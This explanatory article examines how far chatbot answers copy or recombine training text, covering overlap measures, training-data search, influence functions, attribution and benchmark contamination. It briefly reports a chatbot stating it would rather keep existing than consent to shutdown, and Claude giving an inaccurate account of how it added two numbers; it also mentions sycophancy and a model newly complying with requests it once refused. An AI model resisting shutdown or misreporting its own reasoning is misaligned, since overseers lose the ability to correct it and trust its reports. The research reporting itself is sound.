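> The Anne Frank House is the canal-side building where Anne, her family and four other people hid from 1942 to 1944. Day and night, **they had to be very careful not to let the German**s know that anyone was there. Her diary contains the famous line “**In spite of everything I still believe that people are really good at heart.**” A visit will stay with **you, and leave you with memories that will last a** lifetime.

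The answer is invented, but Aerni and colleagues found the first and last bold strings in chatbot outputs and on the web. Each is 50 characters long, counting an adjacent space. The diary quotation has 76 characters and appears on many websites. Together, the three strings make up 176 of the answer's 406 characters, so its overlap rate is at least 43%. Under the 50-token minimum usual in extraction research, the rate is zero, because even the quotation has only 14 words. The black hole passage from Wikipedia would count under either the 50-character or the 50-token minimum.

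The three strings have different origins. The phrase about memories that last a lifetime is standard in travel writing, so a chatbot could produce it without having memorised any particular page. The quotation is certainly a copy, as it should be, because changing its words would be a mistake. The risk with a quotation is crediting it to the wrong source. In an article about the founding of OpenAI, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet credited Elon Musk with a sentence from the company's announcement.

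The string about the Germans is the hardest to judge. Every word in it is ordinary, but Aerni and colleagues found the whole string on only a handful of web pages. Claude 3 Opus may have reproduced part of a page about people in hiding, or it may have arrived at the same eleven words by chance. We can't tell which from the string alone. If the model also completed other passages from one of those pages more often than it completed comparable new text, memorisation would be the better explanation.

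The overlap rate also misses text that depends on a source. The first sentence of the answer adds nothing to the rate, although the model must have learned the dates and the number of people from somewhere. Small edits can also hide a copy. If the chatbot had written "think" instead of "believe" in the quotation, the matching pieces would be 31 and 38 characters long, and the quotation would probably no longer count toward the rate.

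In computer code, renaming a variable has the same effect. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for code with changed names. It finds the 100 most similar pieces of code, then ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the chatbot's code. The researchers didn't try to trace code with altered lines, or code that does the same job in a different way. In such cases the chatbot may have combined what many programs have in common, and there may be no single source to find. There may also be no single source for a paraphrased fact about the Anne Frank House. Methods that compare meanings can detect paraphrases, but they also match independent explanations of the same fact.

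Coincidental matches become more common as the reference text grows. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) searched the training data of two models for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. It found 358 of the sentences in full in a collection of 464 billion tokens and 826 in Olmo 3's pretraining data, which is about 13 times as large. Some probably match because websites have republished the volunteers' sentences. Still, both searches used the same sentences, and the share found rose from 18% to 41%. Overlap rates from studies with different reference texts therefore can't be compared directly.

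### Searching a model's own training data

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search that data instead of the web snapshot. Searching it quickly is difficult because an answer of a few hundred tokens contains tens of thousands of possible strings, and OLMo 2's training data has trillions of tokens.

Liu and colleagues sorted the training data in advance so that OLMoTrace could search it quickly. Their index lists every position in every document, ordered by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. For each token in an answer, the program takes the text from that token onwards and finds where it would fall in the index. The entry that shares the longest opening stretch with it must be directly before or after that place, so the program only has to check those two entries. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one, runs past the end of a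 sentence, or begins or ends in the middle of a word.

Most of the remaining matches are too ordinary to be interesting. For each match, the program multiplies the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or up to 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by their similarity to the whole conversation. The search and retrieval take about 4.5 seconds.

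For example, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a chatbot's Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The program leaves out most of the matches it finds, so the share of an answer it highlights doesn't measure how much of the answer overlaps with the training data.

Barmina and colleagues built a faster version of this search for large numbers of outputs and used it in a test called PropMe, which compares what a model reproduces when someone deliberately tries to extract training data with what it reproduces otherwise. They tested three open base models: Olmo 3 32B, a smaller model called Comma, and DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. They prompted each model in several ways and generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt. For prompts made of ordinary sentences, they used only ones that did not occur in the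 training data.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to long matches far less often than the openings of training documents did. Even when given such an opening, the model reproduced the document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a test that checks only for the correct continuation misses them.

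The results without a prompt are more surprising. Given only the marker for the start of a document, the base model Olmo 3 produced a long match in 41.4% of its outputs. The lowest figure, 1.9%, is for DFM Decoder's matches with English text, mainly because that model usually wrote Danish without a prompt. In the other three combinations of model and training data, the models reproduced about as much with no prompt as with the opening of a training document, or more.

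Most of the matching text was boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 Olmo 3 outputs with long matches and classed 72 as coding exercises or other code. Comma produced many software licences and template pages, and DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from old newspapers. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain all the long matches, though. Comma produced long matches to strings that occur only once in the data in 6.6% of outputs generated without a prompt and 5.1% of outputs prompted with the opening of a training document.

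These models aren't chatbots, and people almost always give a chatbot a prompt. Barmina and colleagues also warn that post-training could make a model reproduce more or less of its training data, so their percentages don't carry over to chatbots. The comparison of Llama's base and chat versions in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* suggests that post-training makes a model reproduce less. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), which compares meanings instead of exact strings, also reports more novelty in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

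### What is known about newer chatbots

No one appears to have published a repeat of Aerni and colleagues' study with chatbots from 2025 or 2026. The figures of 7% to 15% are for models from 2024, and those for newer models could be higher or lower. Newer models have trained on more model-written text, for example, which may contain fewer exact passages from the web but more stock phrases.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the style of AI-written research papers, includes the closest test of current models. The study gave several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, the title and abstract of a real paper and had them write a full paper. It then searched the output for runs of 8 and 13 words that also occurred in the rest of the real paper, with an unrelated paper as a control. It concluded that the models had not reproduced the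 papers from a 2019 conference, which were probably in the training data. This is good evidence against one kind of copying, but it can't show how much the models took from all other papers, because the search covered only two papers for each output.

Court cases have produced much larger samples, but the companies being sued supplied the figures. In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, as MLex (2025) reports, so they don't cover newer models. The New York Times and the Daily News have asked the judge to declare the sample unreliable. They accuse OpenAI of replacing millions of the conversations in it, which the company denies, according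 to Punto Informatico's *New York Times: OpenAI sapeva delle violazioni del copyright*.

Microsoft reported a much higher rate for its chatbot Copilot. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations, or about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with the news publishers' text. Copilot can search the web, so it may have taken some of those words from an article it had retrieved. Both companies counted only matches with text from the publishers that sued them. A sentence from Wikipedia, a software manual or a travel blog would count towards Aerni and colleagues' overlap rate but not towards either of these figures.

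## Which training documents influence an answer

OLMoTrace can match a phrase in an answer to a web page, but the model might have written the phrase even if that page had not been in its training data. A page can also affect an answer that shares no phrase with it. For example, if a chatbot advises a visitor to book the Anne Frank House weeks ahead, pages about queues at the Louvre may have made that advice more likely, even if none of them mentions Amsterdam.

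Researchers therefore define a document's influence by a counterfactual. They ask how probable the answer would be if the developers had trained the model in the same way but without the document. For a document $z$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the influence is

$$\log p_{\text{with } z}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{without } z}(y \mid x)$$

A positive value means that the document made the answer more likely.

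To directly measure a document's influence on an answer, researchers have to retrain the model more than once, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models if they start from different random numbers. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a measurement for 50 passages from a training set of 1,024, using the smallest version of GPT-2. It took 2,550 training runs, so nobody could do this for every document a chatbot was trained on.

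### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect from the finished model. Instead of removing a document, they work out how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more or less in training. With $N$ training documents, the estimated influence is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

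Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. The first gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)$, gives, for each weight, the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as that weight increases. The last one, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, gives the corresponding rates for the loss on the document. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.

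The Hessian, $H$, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. In directions where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights makes the model noticeably worse on other documents, so one document can't move the weights far. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the estimated shift small in those directions and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

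Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ and recommends booking ahead for any museum with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its three training documents are pages on the Louvre and the Uffizi that recommend booking, and a page on a village museum that says there's no need. Training gives $p = 2/3$, the share of documents that recommend booking.

A user now asks about the Anne Frank House, and the model recommends booking. The gradient of this answer's log-probability is $1-p = 1/3$. The gradient of the loss is $-1/3$ for the Louvre page and $2/3$ for the village museum's page. The curvature is $p(1-p) = 2/9$, and its inverse is 4.5. The Louvre page's estimated influence is therefore $-\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times 4.5 \times (-\frac{1}{3}) = 0.17$. In a case this small, we can also calculate the true value by retraining.

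| Document | Estimated influence | Influence from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre: book ahead | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| Uffizi: book ahead | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| Village museum: no need | −0.33 | −0.41 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are too small because removing one of three pages is a big change. With 2,000 pages that recommend booking and 1,000 that advise against it, the estimate for a single page that recommends booking is within 0.1% of the true value. None of the three pages mentions the Anne Frank House, but they influence the answer because the model uses the same weight for every museum.

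A large model has too many weights for an exact calculation. With 52 billion weights, the Hessian has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Their approximation treats the model's layers as independent and covers only some of the weights. In most experiments, they ranked at least 10 million 512-token passages of pretraining text by their influence on a particular answer. Many of the answers came from an early version of Anthropic's chatbot.

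For the smallest model, the top passages often just shared words with the question or answer. For example, one question was how many clips Natalia sold if 48 friends bought one in April and half as many did in May. A high-ranking passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the metal clips that hold up an elevator car. For the largest model, the top passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a sum of the number of friends each of four girls had.

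In another example, a user asked the chatbot whether it consented to being shut down, and it replied that it would rather go on existing. The smallest model's most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, which shared words such as "existing" with the answer. For the largest model, the most influential passage was from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew has to leave its computer, Hal, behind. The second most influential was about a man close to death in a desert. Larger models also showed more influence across languages, with English passages affecting the same answer in Korean or Turkish.

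Simple facts were an exception to this trend. When the answer was that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation, the top passages often contained that information even for the smallest model.

Many passages influenced each answer. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, few passages scored above 0.1 and none reached 1, the score at which a single passage would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. They also tested six famous quotations to check that the method could detect copying, and the top passages always contained the exact words. They found no clear case of a copied sentence in the chatbot's ordinary answers. This is evidence against the stitching account, although they searched only part of the training text and calculated influence on base models smaller than the chatbot.

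### Facts and methods

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares how models answer factual questions with how they solve mathematics problems. The researchers used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, which asked for a short calculation like $(7-4) \times 7$, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. For every question, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents and looked for the answer in the top 500.

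| Type of question | Answer in the top 500, smaller model | Answer in the top 500, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower rate. One asked when Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

For the reasoning questions, the top documents often demonstrated a method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from any two points. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, although the numbers were different. There was no such overlap for most factual questions or for most control questions, which resembled the reasoning questions but required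 no reasoning.

These results suggest that the models solve such problems with a general method learned from many documents, at least for familiar kinds of problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers experimental support for the idea that training data can help a model without supplying any of its wording. Models trained first on abstract, structured data learned more from the language, code or mathematics they trained on next.

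### How far to trust the rankings

Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models may still have memorised the answers to the reasoning questions from documents too rare to appear in it. The researchers reply that the sample did contain relevant answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents with the result of at least one step, and these documents ranked below the top 500. This is a good reply for arithmetic, but for slopes and linear equations they found only three such steps, so the argument there depends more on the overlap between questions.

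A more basic objection is that the formula assumes training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Real training usually stops earlier, and a neural network's loss has many low points. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions are therefore a poor match for actual retraining. The scores instead approximate a local effect, which is how the finished model would change if the document counted slightly more while the weights and predictions stayed close to their present values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies the method to grammar, interprets its scores in the same way.

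The local effect may miss things that a model learns over a whole training run. For example, Grosse and colleagues invented a first president of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that named the office before the man strongly influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that named the man first had much less influence, regardless of the rest of the sentence. This sensitivity to order may be a real limitation of how models learn, but the researchers warn that full training might overcome it.

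In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum, and add that a change in the weights may not change the model's behavior. Ruis and colleagues, however, found that removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining a 7-billion-weight model lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. Both results can be right, since scores too noisy to identify a single document may still pick out a useful group.

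Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the rankings against a known cause. They trained small models with and without sentences of a certain kind and chose test questions that only the model trained on those sentences got right. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question were of that kind. The share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" and at most 35% for facts.

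With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the researchers' scaling of the scores favours very short sentences. These models were tiny, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the rankings might be better for larger ones.

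Ordinary keyword search sometimes does as well as influence methods. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, it beat all the influence methods on one grammatical pattern, tied with the best of them on another and did worse on everything else. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks disagree in the same way, and Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found no method that was best at every task. Part of the problem is that many benchmarks score methods on finding documents that state the answer, even though the model may have learned it from other documents.

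### Removing text and training again

Retraining without some of the text avoids these approximations. In 2021, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used it to define counterfactual memorisation. They trained many models on random subsets of a collection and compared how well models predicted a document if they had or hadn't trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(z) = \text{average score on } z \text{ with } z \text{ in training} - \text{average score on } z \text{ without it}$$

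Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a particular document contributed to a model's memorisation of a text. A stock phrase scores low because models predict it whether or not they were trained on that document. One copy of a passage that appears in thousands of documents would also score low, even if the model can recite the passage, because removing that copy leaves all the others. Extracting a text shows that the model's weights hold it, but not how much any one document contributed.

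How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on the number of relevant training documents. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when the names in the question and answer appeared together more often in the pretraining text. This correlation could have other causes, since a famous fact may also be easier to guess. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which researchers retrained models after removing or anonymising names, and the models learned fewer facts.

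Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that a model can also get facts right without training on sentences that state them. They tested their Wikipedia model on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in its training text, and it got about 660 (20.5%) right. They then deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names from one of these facts. If a name was fairly rare, they deleted every sentence that mentioned it. A model trained on the remaining text got 261 of the 660 facts wrong but still got about 400 right.

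The search may have missed sentences that used a different form of a name. The questions were also multiple-choice, and a model can sometimes pick the right answer from indirect evidence, for instance by linking a Polish surname with a birthplace in Poland.

The retrained model also got about 160 facts right that the first model had got wrong. The researchers think that deleting text about one answer, such as Warsaw, made the model less likely to give it when the correct answer was another, such as Prague. But they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

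A date limit removes far more text at once. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from scanned books. They then measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events. The difference between periods was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text.

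The base version of the 1913 model also scored 43.3% on a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 77.4%. Qwen3-4B was trained on much more text, in much cleaner copies, so the gap doesn't isolate the influence of text written after 1913.

Later text is hard to keep out completely. Scanned books often contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes. Luo and colleagues describe another model, with a 1930 cutoff, that correctly named the US president of 1936.

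Post-training can also introduce modern text, since the example answers are written by people and models today. For their chat version, Luo and colleagues therefore took the content words of every answer from a source written before 1913, though Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the date limit to both pretraining and post-training, and screens example conversations for anything that requires knowledge from 2000 or later.

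### Tracing behaviour to post-training data

Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. ranked only pretraining text, so their results can't show how example answers or ratings affect a chatbot. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied the preference pairs used to train OLMo 2. For each pair, they ran the preferred and rejected answers through the model from before preference training and recorded the difference in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They did the same with the model's own answers from before and after preference training. If the two differences pointed in a similar direction, the pair had probably contributed to the change in the model's behaviour.

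This method linked groups of pairs to some familiar chatbot habits, including bold section titles and wordy replies to a simple "Hi". It also linked some pairs to an unwanted change in which the model began to comply with certain requests that it used to refuse. When the researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeated the preference training, the unwanted behaviour became 63% less common. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead made it 78% less common.

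This is stronger evidence than a ranking alone because the researchers retrained the model and saw the behaviour change. GPT-4o had graded the answers in these pairs, so the cause they found was not a contractor's opinion.

The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to trace. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A few example answers introduced the response, and a bonus during reinforcement learning strengthened it. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the answers that had earned the bonus and retraining made the response 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The bonus answers were clearly a cause, but influence methods couldn't reliably find them. In two of three runs, ranking the training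 steps by how much the weights changed worked at least as well as the best influence method. Rankings of individual answers varied from run to run, and even between fresh sets of answers from the same model.

Nautiyal planted a single cause so that there would be something to find, but some traits may come from a large part of the data. He cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was so widespread in the preference data that they couldn't filter it out without discarding much of the set.

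## Recombining known text and answering new questions

A model can draw on thousands of documents to produce an answer that none of them contains. People who say that a chatbot "only recombines" human writing usually mean this as a criticism, but how strong a criticism it is depends on what the chatbot recombines.

### Phrases, facts and methods

If the pieces are phrases, the claim means that every phrase in a chatbot's answer already exists somewhere as text. This is false for all but the shortest phrases. Merrill and colleagues found that most ten-token runs in Pythia's text were new. Most pairs of tokens had appeared before, but this was also true of human text.

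A chatbot can also recombine facts. A user might ask which opened first, the Rijksmuseum's present building (1885) or the Concertgebouw, an Amsterdam concert hall (1888). Many web pages give one date or the other, but perhaps none compares them. Even this kind of recombination requires a small inference as well as the two dates.

The claim that chatbots only recombine their training text is weak if the pieces they recombine are methods. A chatbot that plans a four-hour route for a visitor with a pushchair is applying a familiar planning method to a new case. It didn't invent that method, but travel agents also use methods they didn't invent, as do most engineers and mathematicians most of the time. Ruis and colleagues found that documents demonstrating a method influence a model's calculations, which suggests that models do recombine methods.

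### Sums that nobody has written down

Addition makes the difference between looking up an answer and applying a method easy to count. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, and so $8.1 \times 10^{15}$ ordered pairs of them. Olmo 3's pretraining text has $5.93 \times 10^{12}$ tokens. Even if every token were a complete sum, and no sum occurred twice, the text would cover only

$$\frac{5.93 \times 10^{12}}{8.1 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.07\%$$

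of the pairs. A model that looked up its answers would get about one random pair in 1,400 right. With ten times as much text it would still fail more than 99% of the time. A model that reliably adds random eight-digit numbers without a calculator must therefore be computing the answers.

In the addition method taught at school, each column holds two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ possible cases. To add 47,385,962 and 38,617,459, we start with the rightmost column, 2 + 9 = 11, write 1 and carry 1. The next column is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. We continue to the leftmost column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and get 86,003,421. Quite possibly nobody had ever added these two numbers before, though the column sums appear in many texts. These 200 facts and a rule for carrying give the right answer for all $8.1 \times 10^{15}$ pairs of eight-digit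 numbers, even if one calls this recombination.

Early models were somewhere between looking up answers and using a general method for addition. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right. They searched its training data for 2,000 of the test problems and found only 17, so lookup can't explain the score. But GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of five-digit additions right, so it hadn't learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

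### The stochastic parrot argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published nearly two years before ChatGPT was released, is the best-known statement of the stitching account. Much of the paper is about the environmental impact of large models and the prejudice in their training text. It also argues that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, and that a language model has no access to meaning because it trains only on forms. On this view, the model produces text without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or the reader, and the text seems coherent because readers can't help looking for a meaning and supply one themselves. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of forms from its training data according to how often they go together.

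The premise that models train only on forms fits the models of 2021 better than today's, many of which also train on images. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't imply that a model can't represent what the text is about. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board. They could still work out from the model's activations which squares held which player's pieces. When they edited those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

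In a further run, the training data left out every Othello game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. The model still predicted legal moves in such games 99.98% of the time. It had evidently learned something about the game beyond the sequences it had trained on. Othello has a few strict rules, though, so we can't infer from this experiment how well a chatbot represents a real place such as Amsterdam.

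Horoscopes and vague or flattering chatbot answers can seem accurate because readers interpret them generously. A reader's interpretation has no effect when a machine checks the answer, for example by running software tests on a program the chatbot wrote.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from the claim that language models work without meaning to the claim that they stitch together text they were trained on. A pocket calculator has no intention to communicate and presumably understands nothing, yet it produces correct sums that nobody has written down. Bender and colleagues could therefore be right that language models understand nothing and still be wrong about how the models produce their text. Whether a system trained on linguistic forms can understand them depends on what understanding means, and measuring how new its answers are won't settle that.

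### The blurry JPEG argument

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a photocopying error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and in the copy all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the photocopier had stored similar-looking parts of the page only once. This is a form of lossy compression, which discards detail to make a file smaller. The JPEG format uses lossy compression on photographs.

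Chiang, a science-fiction writer, argues that ChatGPT is like a lossy compression of the web. The model is much smaller than its training text, so it can't keep all of it. When someone asks for a detail it hasn't kept, it fills the gap with something plausible, as image software estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours. This would explain hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, as compression errors. Like wrong room sizes on a compressed copy of a floor plan, they look clear enough to go unnoticed. Chiang also argues that because the chatbot can't quote exactly, it has to reword, and that we mistake this for understanding, as we might with a student who puts a textbook into her own words.

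The premise about size is correct, given the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight. The explanation of hallucinations is plausible for obscure facts such as a museum's opening date, though it doesn't account for why a model guesses instead of responding "I don't know". The premise that whatever fills the gaps must be a blur is doubtful. Chiang himself notes that the most efficient way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those, which allows every sum to be recovered exactly. He argued that GPT-3 had not worked out these rules, because its accuracy fell to about 10% for five-digit numbers. That was fair evidence about GPT-3, but it makes the argument depend on how well a given model performs, and models have changed a great deal since.

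Chiang also wrote that if developers became willing to train new models on the output of old ones, that should give us confidence in the quality of the output. He expected them to be unwilling, but they now do it, and models wrote much of Olmo 3's midtraining text. This doesn't prove that a model trained on another model's output loses nothing, because developers filter such text and often take it from a stronger model than the one they are training.

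### What happens inside a model

There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model's training text could well include them all, so counting can't show how the model adds them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot released in 2024. They trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to reproduce the computations of parts of the model. Its units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer.

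Researchers found that the model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the result was near 92. The other worked only on the last digits, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 and favours results ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. The last-digit feature was also active in very different text where a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped, such as a list of references in which adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication.

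When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. This explanation imitated how people explain addition in the training text. The researchers found that the model had computed the sum by a different method, which textbooks don't teach.

The researchers also gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. It had combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Features for Texas were active in its intermediate steps, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. There was also a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association contributed to the answer as well as inference.

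The readable network only approximates the original model and leaves out part of its computation. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The swap from Texas to California is the most convincing evidence because it changed what the original model wrote.

### Familiar problems with changed details

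A less direct approach is to change a familiar problem slightly, since a model that has only memorized the original may fail where one with a general method should still succeed.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on 11 kinds of task with altered rules. For instance, they asked for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100, or for legal chess openings on a board where knights and bishops have swapped places. The models usually did better than chance but much worse than under the ordinary rules. This is consistent with the models using both general methods and practised routines. The worse results don't show that they were only reciting, since most people would also add more slowly and less accurately in base 9.

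Other researchers tested models on new questions that followed the usual rules. Many models may have trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write about 1,200 new problems of the same difficulty, called GSM1k. The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, as expected if they had memorised some of them. But even these models solved many of the new problems.

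For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple generated 50 versions of each of 100 math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, changing the names and numbers. They found that most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and that adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks lowered one small model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points and that of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5. The researchers concluded that the models were replicating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

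In a reply, Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that chance explains much of the variation between versions. A model that solves 90% of such problems will, on a set of 100, have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 3\%$$

so over 50 sets its scores would typically range from about 83% to 97% even if the changes made no difference. The new numbers were also larger on average, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone. The results with irrelevant remarks are too big for either explanation. They do show that those models often failed to notice what mattered. But a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem has a purpose might subtract the kiwis too, and *GSM-Symbolic* has no human comparison.

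All of these models have successors, so their scores are now history. What carries over is the method, and the reason for needing it.

### When the test is in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. For example, SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, has 500 tasks in which a model must fix faults in real open-source software. Programmers had already fixed all of these faults, and their corrections are public, so anyone who trains a model on public code is likely to include some of the answers.

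In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped recommending it. The audit found that the leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a function name that appears in the original correction but not in the task description. A model that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail, while one that has memorised the correction can pass. Gains in the last few points on such a benchmark may therefore be better evidence of memory than of skill. The models may still have been able to program, since the same faults also made competent models look worse than they were.

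Rewording the questions reduces contamination but can't remove it, because a model may have memorised the solution to a similar question. The best way to avoid this is to test the model on a question that nobody could answer when it was trained.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has many such questions, and a computer can check some of the answers. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The site marked a problem as "open" if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The literature search was useful, but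 people had produced all the solutions it found.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Bloom helped verify the paper. In August the company published ten more results by the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and Bloom called them "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

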